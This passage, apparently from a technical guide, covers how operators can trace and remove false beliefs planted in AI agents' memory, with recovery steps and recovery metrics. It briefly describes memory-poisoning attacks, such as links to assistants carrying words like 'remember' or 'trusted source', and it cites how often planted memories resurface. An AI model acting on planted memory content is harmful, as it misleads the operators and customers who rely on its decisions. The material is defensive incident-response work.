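Language models are poor at making these distinctions themselves. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. The models were right every time. The researchers then withdrew the priority. Accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same because that candidate also had the highest score. The models tended to discard the conclusion along with the reason, which in the Alder case would mean refusing to pay for the fans. Letting them reason briefly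 first raised accuracy in the unchanged-answer cases from 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software decide which beliefs have lost their support.

There is still little evidence that truth maintenance improves an agent's answers. Wang and colleagues applied it to agent memory and found that switching off the step that follows dependencies raised the number of wrong answers on 300 questions from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. They also supplied the links between records, which a real agent would have to record or infer. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that recording the reasons for each verdict was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer checks. This held only to the extent that the agent had written the reasons down.

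### Beliefs in free text and model weights

Doyle's method works on separate statements with explicit reasons, but agents usually store prose. A note such as "Alder is safe, cheap and punctual" combines three claims that may have come from three sources. Withdrawing the inspection record should remove only "safe". A search for the record's exact words may also miss paraphrases. Yang and colleagues had to look for rewritten and partial copies as well as exact ones.

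When an agent writes a note, software can log everything in the agent's context, or the model can list the reasons it used. A full log is less likely to miss a dependency, but it links the note to many documents that had no influence on it, so withdrawing a document would flag too many notes. The model's list is shorter but may leave out the document that influenced the note.

When nobody recorded the links, software has to infer them. *TRACE* (2026) first proposes many possible conflicts between old and new information, then checks each one against the original observations. Two pieces of information don't conflict just because they share a topic. A later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination.

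A belief in a model's weights has no separate entry to mark or delete. Unless the developer retrains the model, the operator has to switch models or give the agent the correct record each time. An operator who supplies the record should also test whether the agent uses it.

### Recovery steps

1. Contain the belief. Stop actions that rely on the suspect record, pause writes to memory, and warn the operators of any agents that received it. Save a copy of the memory as evidence. Work that doesn't depend on the record can continue. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) warns that a request during repairs may combine a corrected fact with an old summary, and suggests marking records as pending so that only the affected tasks wait.

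2. Trace it in both directions. Work back to the document, tool or link that introduced the claim, and forward to every memory, summary, report and decision that used it. Comparing copies of the memory from before and after the first exposure shows which entries that session added or changed. For planted recommendations, Microsoft suggests searching email and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

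3. Retract the claim and its copies. Block the source first, or the agent may save the claim again. Wang and colleagues mark old records as superseded instead of deleting them, so that staff can still see what the agent believed when it placed an order. If tracing fails, the operator can roll the memory back to a copy from before the first exposure. The operator should then restore any later entries that have a known, trustworthy source.

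4. Recompute what depended on it. Start with the earliest affected decision and use the original records, because an old summary may bring the falsehood back. Work in a new session without the old answer in its context. *MemShift* (2026) notes that databases and software build systems benefit from this approach because their rebuilding is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. A language model may word a summary differently each time, so someone should check the important ones.

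5. Notify the people who relied on it. Tell them what was false, when the agent used it, which decisions have changed and which still stand.

### Measuring recovery

For an outage, operators commonly measure how long the service was down. For a false belief, they could record these figures instead:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from when the agent first accepted the claim until someone identified it as false |
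| Decisions affected | Number of decisions that used the claim, and how many the company can't undo |
| Share found | Affected decisions that tracing found, divided by all affected decisions |
| Wrongly withdrawn | Sound decisions that the clean-up cancelled, divided by all sound decisions reviewed |
| Return rate | Share of related questions that bring back the false claim after the clean-up |

Time to detection can be misleading without the number of decisions affected, because an agent might use one false record twice a year and another 50 times a day. Random checks can limit both the time and the number of decisions. If a company checks a random 2% of its agent's decisions against independent evidence, and a check always exposes the false record, the agent will make an average of 50 decisions with that record before a check catches it. Checking 10% reduces the average to ten.

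One clean answer after the repair is weak evidence that the belief is gone. In Yang and colleagues' test of Memora with a full memory, the planted instruction affected about 5% of later tasks. At that rate, an operator would need to run about 55 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a surviving copy, assuming independent results. Questions closely related to the false claim make better tests, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that assistants retrieved planted memories 90 to 98% of the time for related requests and only 3 to 18% of the time for unrelated ones.

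After a real attack, it is hard to measure what share of the affected decisions investigators found, because nobody knows how many they missed. A company can measure this in a drill by planting a false supplier record in a test copy of the system, letting the agent make decisions for a simulated month, and then asking staff to find and repair the damage. The organisers would know every decision that used the record, so they could count the affected decisions that staff missed and the sound ones that staff cancelled.
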